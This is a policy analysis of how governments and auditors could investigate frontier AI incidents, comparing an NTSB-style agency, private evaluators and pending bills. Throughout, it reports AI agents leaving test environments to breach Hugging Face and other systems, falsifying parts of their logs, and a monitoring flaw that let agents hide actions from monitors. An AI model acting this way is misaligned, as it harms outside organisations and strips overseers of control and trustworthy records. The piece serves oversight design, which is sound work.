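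The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports two decisions that bear on incidents. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's safeguards). The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. According to a White House account, those at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

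The task force met the developers again in early December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report of 4 December, says the companies agreed as a result to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. According to the White House, the companies also wanted an independent board to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with their accord. An auditor hired under the accord might be useful after an incident, but the accord gives the government neither investigators nor a right to evidence.

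### What NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend

On 16 October three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and code security, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian networks. NIST contributed through its testing centre, CAISI, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

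The agencies' definitions are an advance, because in July 2025 there was still no consensus on what counted as an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have set these limits, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. The incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so.

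Under that definition, the Hugging Face breach would have counted as soon as the agents left their test environment, whether or not it posed a catastrophic risk. The visa applications appear to qualify too. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's office assistant, would not, because the agencies treat an action as instructed if either the operator or an attacker directed it. An agent that obeys commands hidden in an email is therefore mainly the target of an attack. An investigator might not know at first which kind of case it is, and would have to preserve the same evidence either way.

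National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends practices for handling evidence that address several of the problems METR and Anthropic encountered. Developers should preserve whatever an investigation needs of the model's weights, its intermediate versions from training, the test environment and the network logs. They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct each agent's path, including its reasoning and the actions that safeguards rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the family under investigation should cross-check them. Neither of this summer's investigations fully followed that last practice, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of METR's analysis and Claude reviewed Anthropic's transcripts.

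The agencies also want developers to look for similar agents with the same fault, replay the incident to check that new controls would have caught it, and write an after-action report. They ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily share further details with CAISSI and the NSA. None of these practices is a new legal requirement, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some force in lawsuits and contracts.

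NIST is still working on the technical guidance. On 2 November it published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which presents the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants and plans to revise NIST's general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST may update its advice on log management to cover forensic evidence and events in a model's life cycle. That would help investigators most with incidents that nobody recognised at the time, because only ordinary record-keeping could have saved the evidence.

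### Reports without investigations

Two analyses from September identify the same weakness in the mandatory regimes. In the Lawfare article *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. A company could file its report on time, then delete the logs on its normal schedule without breaching its reporting duty.

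GovAI reaches a similar conclusion about both the state laws and the EU regime. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European law did not require an independent investigation or oblige the company to share the lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
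3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an action to the agent behind it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

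The Hugging Face breach shows why attribution matters. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents. If OpenAI had not made the connection, outsiders would have had little chance of finding out which model to examine.

Preserving data may be the least burdensome of the seven to require, and its absence may do the most damage, because investigators cannot recover lost records. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. Keeping everything would create privacy and security risks, so a workable rule would need time limits and an order to stop deleting data when an incident comes to light.

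The third recommendation would change the most. A public agency, a private auditor or an IVO could carry out the required investigation, but any of them would need enough legal backing to set its scope without the developer's agreement. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often cannot know in advance which details a report should contain. They suggest a short initial notice, followed by a fuller account once the company has contained the problem. In Australia, that would have let OpenAI warn the government before finishing its own inquiry.

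### Candid reports and later liability

A useful incident report records what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that this record is also valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew. National Law Review advises companies to consider running investigations and after-action reports under counsel's direction, so that legal privilege may protect them from disclosure. This advice is sensible for the company, but it could keep the most informative documents from people trying to prevent a similar failure.

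A safe harbour would offer a company some protection in return for prompt disclosure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. US aviation has long had a version of this. Pilots send reports of unsafe events to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

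*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine design choices, including whether to separate the body that receives incident reports from the regulator. That separation would be difficult to achieve under the present federal arrangement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, and the Justice Department's task force is the department's main contact with the Force. A developer reporting to the Force would therefore have reason to expect its report to reach an enforcer.

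Deciding how much a safe harbour should cover is harder than deciding whether to have one. A narrow version would bar the use of the report itself as evidence but leave victims free to prove their case from logs and testimony. A broader version could protect the company from liability for the incident, which would hurt outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in the test that harmed it. The narrow version seems the better place to start, with protection only for companies that report promptly, preserve the evidence and do not mislead investigators. Lawyers might still be wary, since a plaintiff could use the report to find other evidence even if no court will admit the report itself. A state's safe harbour would not bind federal enforcers either. GovAI's proposal to pilot the arrangement is reasonable because nobody yet knows how much more candid companies would be with a given amount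 of protection.

### Why an investigator needs both powers and expertise

METR's team had the expertise to notice that OpenAI's early selection of transcripts was incomplete, but no power to demand the rest. CAISSI, a government body, is in a similar position. It tests frontier models and knows more about them than most agencies, but it relies on developers' cooperation and has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It could not compel a developer to hand over transcripts after an incident.

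A body with subpoena power but no specialists would struggle to specify the records it needs. An official who had never worked with AI agents might ask for "all relevant transcripts" and accept the company's selection. A lawyer reviewing documents would be unlikely to devise the sampling test that exposed the gap in METR's transcripts. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that state attorneys general and courts may lack such specialised knowledge. The European Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, but only if somebody notices what is missing. It has a panel of scientific experts to advise its AI Office, which should help it ask better questions.

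## The case for a government agency with its own investigators

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to put legal powers and technical specialists in the same federal agency. They argued for this in the *Guardian* on 8 September 2026, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes much of the article. They write that when a plane crashes or a chemical plant explodes, government experts arrive with authority to compel evidence, preserve records and tell the public what happened. As far as they knew, nobody had examined the Hugging Face breach without OpenAI's consent.

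Arnold and Llerena propose an agency that could demand documents and testimony, and would have the staff and money to examine the AI systems involved. It could also work with outside groups such as METR. In return, developers would get some assurances. The agency could open an investigation only if an incident met clear criteria, and would have to limit the investigation to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information and give one agency priority, so that developers did not face duplicate investigations.

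OpenAI no longer decides everything that outsiders see, so part of Arnold and Llerena's complaint is out of date. On 30 September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in an inquiry that covers the Hugging Face breach and other cybersecurity incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But Bonta's office enforces the law, and there is still no agency with both the job of establishing the technical facts and the expertise to do it, which was Arnold and Llerena's other complaint.

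Similar proposals go back to at least June 2024, when Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested a voluntary national hub, probably run by NIST, where companies and whistleblowers could report AI failures. The same year, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, called for both mandatory and voluntary reports, and for an independent agency to investigate. Such an agency would need the reports to know what to investigate.

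Supporters want different things from an investigation. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) wants the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. That is a broader task than Arnold and Llerena's, which ends with the incident. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders made a more immediate request. They asked the administration for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach, with help from independent auditors.

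### The Markey bill

The proposal in Congress that most resembles the NTSB is the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. NTSB members are chosen the same way. The new board could subpoena witnesses and evidence but could not regulate anyone. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations, and would look for organisational as well as technical causes. It could therefore examine the staff decisions that METR's agreement with OpenAI left out.

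The board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents involving federal civilian computer systems or non-federal systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. It would also study near misses, weaknesses shared across industries, and failures of regulatory oversight. A voluntary reporting system would collect anonymised accounts of near misses from organisations and individuals.

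Some of the incidents of 2026 fit this description better than others. Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications through a federal system, and OpenAI's agents interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Neither case was obviously "major", though the board might study both as near misses. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face breach fits. A private platform could qualify under ExecutiveGov's description of the bill, but SC Media describes a narrower scope, limited to federal systems and critical infrastructure. Under that scope, the board would have to decide whether a website that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure.

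An AI failure that involves no intrusion might not qualify. One example is the false homicide tip that another Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. A more worrying one would be a model that deceived its developer without accessing anyone else's computers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* has almost the opposite scope, covering harm to safety and rights from general-purpose AI but leaving out attacks on AI systems by outsiders. An agency for frontier AI would need to cover both kinds of incident, since they can look alike at first.

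Neither article gives a budget or a number of staff. These matter more than the number of members, because five appointees can vote on a report but would need staff to read a thousand agent transcripts. The bill had not become law by December 2026. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with a Democratic House.

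### How the NTSB investigates an accident

The NTSB's *M-24-10 Compliance Plan* describes the board as an independent agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country. It has more discretion over rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents and investigates the significant ones, according to PolicyRisk, a website on US policy. The board investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year with roughly 400 employees, who also cover the other modes of transport. It can do this because most of the aviation accidents involve small private aircraft and need only a small team.

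The NTSB sends a "go team" of three to a dozen specialists to a major accident, led by an investigator in charge. One specialist may examine the engines, another the flight recorders, and others the crew's training and fatigue. An AI go team would combine forensic and interviewing skills with machine learning expertise. It might also have to work out which developer to investigate. Before OpenAI came forward about the Hugging Face breach, a federal team could have started with Hugging Face's logs and asked every large developer to search its own systems for matching activity.

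The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes charge of or releases them. NTSB investigators can also inspect and test the wreckage, and subpoena records. An AI developer would have the same duty to preserve logs, model weights and the test environment from the moment it learned of an incident. The agency would also need a secure place to run a dangerous model, which METR lacked. This could be its own facility or one it controlled on the developer's premises.

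Even investigators with strong powers cannot obtain records that no longer exist. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the NTSB found that four bolts meant to secure it were missing. Boeing could not find any record of the factory work in which the panel was removed, and it had already recorded over the security footage. The NTSB still traced the failure to Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, but it had to rely heavily on interviews and other indirect evidence. Investigators have flight recorders to examine after a crash because regulators required airlines to fit them in advance, and frontier AI would need a similar rule for logging.

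Investigators also need the manufacturer's knowledge. The NTSB gets it by inviting the airline, the aircraft and engine makers, unions and others to join as parties. Each party contributes technical staff, not lawyers or insurers, and they work under the NTSB's direction. They help establish the facts and may propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members decide the probable cause. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation because the company had discussed non-public details with journalists.

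After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's researchers could have been parties, along with engineers from Hugging Face and the people who designed the ExploitGym test. This would have reversed the terms METR worked under. The agency would have set the questions and the dates, and OpenAI would have needed the agency's permission to publish anything from the investigation. OpenAI could still have asked for redactions, but the agency would have ruled on them under a published law. One weakness of this system is that the party that knows most about the product may also have the most to lose from the findings. This would be worse in AI, because NTSB engineers can check a manufacturer's explanation of a broken part against public engineering knowledge, while outsiders know much less about how a company trained its model. An AI agency would therefore need people who could recognise a convenient explanation.

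The NTSB does not assign blame or fine anyone, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can admit much of the factual material its investigators collect. These limits make it easier for companies to cooperate, but companies can still be sued, and people who sue often have to wait for the investigators to release data or wreckage. An AI agency that copied this arrangement should publish the factual record early, so that a victim such as Hugging Face could establish its losses without waiting for a final report.

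The NTSB also has priority over other federal investigations, unless the attorney general concludes that somebody may have caused the accident through an intentional crime. An AI incident could make that exception hard to apply. The Hugging Face breach first looked like a hack, and the company reported it to law enforcement. The FBI might reasonably have led the investigation until OpenAI recognised its own agents. A law would need to specify when the safety agency takes over. Priority over other federal agencies also would not settle a dispute with California over the same records.

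After an investigation, the NTSB can only make recommendations. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, partly because the FAA's own mistakes may have contributed to an accident. But it depends on the FAA to turn many of its recommendations into rules, and the Department of Transportation has to answer them formally. The United States has no comparable regulator for frontier AI. Recommendations from an AI board would go to developers, Congress and agencies with partial authority, and a developer could decline them if it was willing to accept some bad publicity. Requiring developers to reply publicly within 90 days would at least show which recommendations they had rejected.

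### Why employ investigators permanently

A government could write these powers into law and still hire a new team for each case. One reason to keep permanent staff is that they would remember earlier cases. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reached real computer systems from tests that were supposed to be contained, and each developer had to work out for itself what had gone wrong. Investigators who had already handled one such case would know to check the network settings, look for message boards and ask who had noticed the early warnings. They could also warn the other developers. This works only if companies notice and report their incidents. If OpenAI had reported the message board it saw in May as a near miss, an agency might have been able to compare it with the June alert.

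A public agency could also compare evidence that rival companies will not show one another. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the surrounding systems, and suspected that these rewards had encouraged the probing. Anthropic found no definitive root cause in its training data for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. An investigator with access to both companies' training records could look for the same rewards at Anthropic. If such rewards were common there too but had not led to similar behaviour, OpenAI's explanation would look weaker.

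A private group can do some of this. METR compared four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report*. But the companies chose to take part, and some of the incidents they supplied are anonymous, which makes it harder to connect them with the same developer's later failures. An agency could know which developer each incident involved without telling competitors.

Permanent staff would also be ready on the first day of an investigation. METR and Redwood had to negotiate an agreement first, then spent two visits finding out which records they needed. An agency could prepare a standard demand for evidence in advance, including the sampling test METR used to find what was missing. It could also test its analysis software on old cases and clear staff to handle trade secrets. This work doesn't require a large organisation, but it does require staff between incidents.

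The remaining argument for a public agency is accountability. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* argues that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what information reaches outsiders, and that these voluntary practices cannot replace public governance. A public agency can explain to Congress why it opened one case and declined another. It also does not need a developer to invite it back, a concern that METR admits influenced some of its drafting. However, public investigators face political pressures, and they can build up knowledge of past cases only if they stay in the job.

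### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Regulators certify an airliner's design, and many aircraft are built to it. If investigators find a faulty part in one, airlines can check the others for it. Frontier models have no certified design to compare them with. But they are more uniform than aircraft in one respect, because every copy of a given model version has the same weights, so a fault in the weights is in every copy.

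The fault may still appear only in certain settings. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a NIST workshop, describes an AI system's behaviour as closely tied to its data, its components and the context in which it runs. It also notes that the causes are hard to establish from what an observer can see. An investigator might therefore learn why agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test without finding out how the same model would behave in an office.

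Developers also replace their models quickly. A major NTSB investigation usually takes a year or more, which is acceptable when aircraft stay in service for decades. An AI developer could have withdrawn the model before a similar report came out. Findings about that model's tendencies would then be of limited use, but findings about the organisation could stay useful for longer. A badly isolated test environment is dangerous whichever model runs in it, and so is an on-call team that doesn't know when to stop a run. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations at any time. An AI agency would have to rely on such early publications more than the NTSB does.

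Unlike a crashed aircraft, an AI agent can falsify evidence, and the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of their logs. Developers can also delete logs by accident or on schedule. But investigators can copy logs without damaging them and, although they could never do this with a pilot, can rerun a preserved model hundreds of times with small changes to its instructions.

Aviation investigators also have a long list of known failures from past accidents, such as metal fatigue and ice on the wings. AI investigators would have a much shorter list, and might have to report that they could not determine the cause, as the NTSB sometimes does. The record of the US Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modelled on the NTSB, suggests that this kind of investigation does not require standard products. Chemical plants differ widely and have no certified common design, but with a few dozen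 staff the Board has investigated explosions and found causes in maintenance and management that other plants could learn from.

The lack of cases may be a stronger objection. The NTSB's investigators stay in practice by handling a thousand accidents a year, while few serious AI incidents are publicly known. METR's count of 44 includes many that harmed nobody outside the company. The Institute for Law & AI partly answers this objection in a commentary, arguing that real incidents can help settle political and empirical disputes about a technology that is still hard to predict. On that view, each early case is worth more effort than a routine one. The best reply to the objection is to start with a small agency and a narrow set of cases, since the Institute's argument doesn't show that the country needs 400 AI investigators.

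### Choosing the cases

Arnold and Llerena's "clear triggers" would limit the workload, but a careless definition could exclude the most instructive cases. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous AI systems shut down, illustrates the problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill's reporting duty covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that the developer offers to others. Either limit might exclude the Hugging Face breach, even though the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

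A better trigger would depend on what happened, regardless of where it started. An agency could be required to investigate whenever an agent broke into an outside organisation's systems without instructions, seriously hurt someone, or disabled the controls meant to stop it. The agency could choose which near misses and lesser incidents to investigate. The NTSB works similarly, in that it must investigate in aviation but has more choice in other transport. Anthropic's and Google's breaches would have qualified along with OpenAI's, which suggests several such cases in a bad year, not hundreds.

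The agency would also need enough evidence to judge whether a case qualified. The Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* proposes that companies give independent investigators enough technical evidence to reconstruct what a system did, what permissions it had, which safeguards failed and what changed afterwards. If companies had to provide this evidence at the reporting stage, the agency could reject minor cases without opening a full investigation.

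### Where to put the investigators

With so few cases, a new agency might spend most of its first year on offices and hiring. Supporters could instead place the investigators inside a body that already exists.

| Location | What it would start with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New independent board, as in the Markey bill | Subpoena power and no regulatory duties | No staff or equipment at first |
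| Board inside CISA, as in the ROOT CAUSE Act | Experience of cyber incidents | Less independence, and a focus on cybersecurity |
| Unit inside CAISSI | Staff who test frontier models | No power to compel evidence, and possible conflicts with its own tests |
| Branch of the NTSB | Investigators, legal powers and an established procedure | Little AI expertise |

The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 18 November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says that the board could not regulate, enforce rules or assign liability, and that the bill covers conflicts of interest and access to information. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that the board would publish its criteria for choosing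 cases and need a majority vote to open one. This would give the board more discretion than a mandatory trigger would, but also let it avoid awkward cases. A board inside CISA might hesitate to examine CISA's own response to an attack. A separate bill would let CISA test a scheme for recruiting AI specialists.

CAISSI has the most relevant technical knowledge. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a House proposal that uses the centre's earlier name would give it $300 million over three years and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries. The funding would raise its annual budget about tenfold. But CAISSI may have tested the model that later fails, and its investigators would then have to ask whether their colleagues had missed something. Developers might also share less during testing if they thought the same organisation could subpoena them later.

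Senator Warner's office (2026) has published draft legislation for another kind of internal board. The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within an existing institute, and the directors of NIST and CISA would be among those choosing its members. The board's stated purpose is to address AI risks, which is much broader than investigating incidents. Dividing the appointments among several officials might limit one agency's control over the board, but most of those officials would still serve under the same president.

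The NTSB already knows how to run an investigation and has spent decades defending its independence, but it is weak in AI. Its *M-25-21 Compliance Plan*, which covers the board's own use of AI, lists limited specialised talent and computing resources among the obstacles. An AI branch would have to recruit almost all its technical staff. The approach has also drawn interest at state level. A guide from Utah and the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, compares AI incident investigation with the NTSB's work, according to StateScoop, though one of the people behind the guide said this was still "a ways off".

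Congress placed the NTSB in the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. An AI unit could likewise start inside CAISSI and become independent later, which would be quicker than setting up a new board. But the law would have to give the unit's head subpoena power and control over which cases to open, whom to hire and what to publish. Without those protections, it would be better to wait for a new board, because one of the first serious cases could involve a model that CAISSI had tested and found acceptable.

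## The case for hiring private auditors and evaluators

Even an agency with full legal powers would need people who can read agent transcripts and rerun models. Supporters of private auditing point out that many of these people already work for outside organisations. They want government to use this expertise by requiring developers to hire an auditor, accrediting auditors, or contracting with auditors directly.

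UK AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, employs its own specialists but still planned to have one of these organisations, METR, independently review an incident in its own testing. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

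### Speed, pay and access

METR and Redwood were on OpenAI's premises nine days after the company traced the Hugging Face breach to its agents. They did not have to wait for Congress to pass a law or the Senate to confirm anyone. The United States has no permanent agency to investigate AI failures, though one might act as quickly once it existed.

Private organisations also set their own salaries. In six months METR raised commitments worth about seven times the annual budget of the federal testing centre. Auditors may still be unable to outbid the developers. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times what a typical American professor of economics or philosophy earns, and that access to the newest models may tempt outside experts even more than money.

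A contract can give auditors the same access without anyone leaving for a developer, and it can cover material that the law may not. The European Commission may have to argue in court that its powers extend to a model that was never on sale, whereas a developer can agree to give auditors access to one. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but they can write rules about devices and redactions into the contract. They can't keep everything from the government this way, though. The FTC plans to demand information from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, Mint reports.

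Private oversight has sometimes come before regulation. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recalls that insurers funded Lloyd's Register to find out which ships were likely to sink, and that fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices. In both cases, the insurers paying for the inspections stood to lose money if the inspectors were wrong. An AI developer that pays for its own audit has less reason to want the auditor to find problems.

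### Who chooses, who pays and who receives the findings

"Private auditing" covers at least four arrangements, and they give the developer very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider? | Who pays? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer invites an evaluator | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | The developer, and the public as far as the agreement allows |
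| The law requires an audit | Usually the developer, perhaps from an official list | The developer | The developer, and whoever else the law names |
| Evaluators work inside the developer with staff-level access | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | Depends on the agreement | The developer, and the public after redactions |
| A government contracts experts | The government | The government | The government, which decides what to publish |

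The METR and Redwood inquiry belongs in the first row. AISI is a public body, but its plan belongs there too because AISI was choosing who would examine its own incident.

The arrangement in the last row gives the developer the least control, but a contractor can obtain only what the government that hired it can obtain. If the federal testing centre hired METR now, METR would gain no right to OpenAI's transcripts. The European Commission, however, can demand access for the experts it appoints.

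### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first of the three states with frontier AI laws to require an audit. From 2028, the largest developers must have an independent third party audit them every year. According to LaRoche, these are developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models that take a great deal of computing power to train.

In August, California's legislature passed AB 1405, which would create a state registry of AI auditors. Under a 2025 version of the bill, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct to it. Such a registry would help a government find an auditor quickly after an incident and avoid one with a poor record, but it would not by itself establish that any listed auditor could investigate a failure.

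The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than either state. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, in the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* highlights the bill's power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would need an annual independent audit. Companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, probably about five of them, would also have to retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

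The bill would also override state rules on audits, so Illinois's requirement could end before the first audit. It provides no public investigators to take over when an auditor finds something alarming. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department would gain no power to subpoena documents and no money for the work. Like the Markey bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

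Developers have reason to like audits, because they are predictable and a company can prepare for them. In June, before the summer's incidents became public, Google proposed a policy framework that included government-overseen audits of frontier models. AVERI, a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, wants more demanding audits. It has proposed four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. The higher levels would be much more useful after an incident, because the auditor would already know the systems and hold some of the records.

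### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

By early December the companies had agreed to hire their auditors before the end of the year. OpenAI already counts the agreements it signed with four organisations in November towards the accord. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said they support its commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. Counting these organisations as auditors is generous, because they are mostly studying particular research questions. None of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments,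 according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

OpenAI had promised more than this in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay on 12 September that independent evaluators should work inside frontier developers, and Anthropic committed to the idea. Perez (2026) records in *The Law of Stop* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

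OpenAI had by then tried a small version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at the company to examine how it monitors its agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified the company's claim that it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards.

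On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of its new programme.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
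| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. Both are long compared with the Hugging Face inquiry, but still temporary. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face breach as its example. Instead it will study one training run, though it can set its own priorities within that run. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

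Critics focused on the assessors' limited access to OpenAI's staff and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to Slack, the staff messaging platform. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge.

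OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The terms on redactions have improved since the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule about employees would still be a serious obstacle after an incident, because an engineer who had ignored a warning, or whose manager had, is unlikely to speak freely if the company knows about the conversation beforehand.

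Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the company's summer incidents and includes access to employees. In early December, Amodei published a second essay that proposed legislation and, according to thezvi in *AI #197*, described steps the company had taken on its own.

### Whether an auditor can investigate

Audits run on a schedule, so if an agent escapes in February and the auditor arrives the following January, the records may be gone unless someone ordered the developer to keep them. An auditor can also pass a company while missing a failure that the standard doesn't mention. For example, an audit of whether Anthropic had run its planned tests before release would not have revealed that the plan lacked a certain kind of cyber exercise.

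The monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI shows how evaluation differs from investigation. For an evaluator, finding the flaw is a useful result, and the developer can fix it. An investigator would also search old records for agents that had used the flaw, then ask how long it had been there and whether anyone knew. One of Apollo's assignments, assessing whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, comes close to an investigation. If Apollo finds an attempt, it may need records from another training run or an interview with someone outside its approved list, and OpenAI would have to agree.

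The Hugging Face inquiry was productive largely because the investigators kept asking for more data after the first agreement proved too narrow. A firm paid a fixed fee to work through a checklist has less reason to make such requests, and a developer has less reason to tolerate them.

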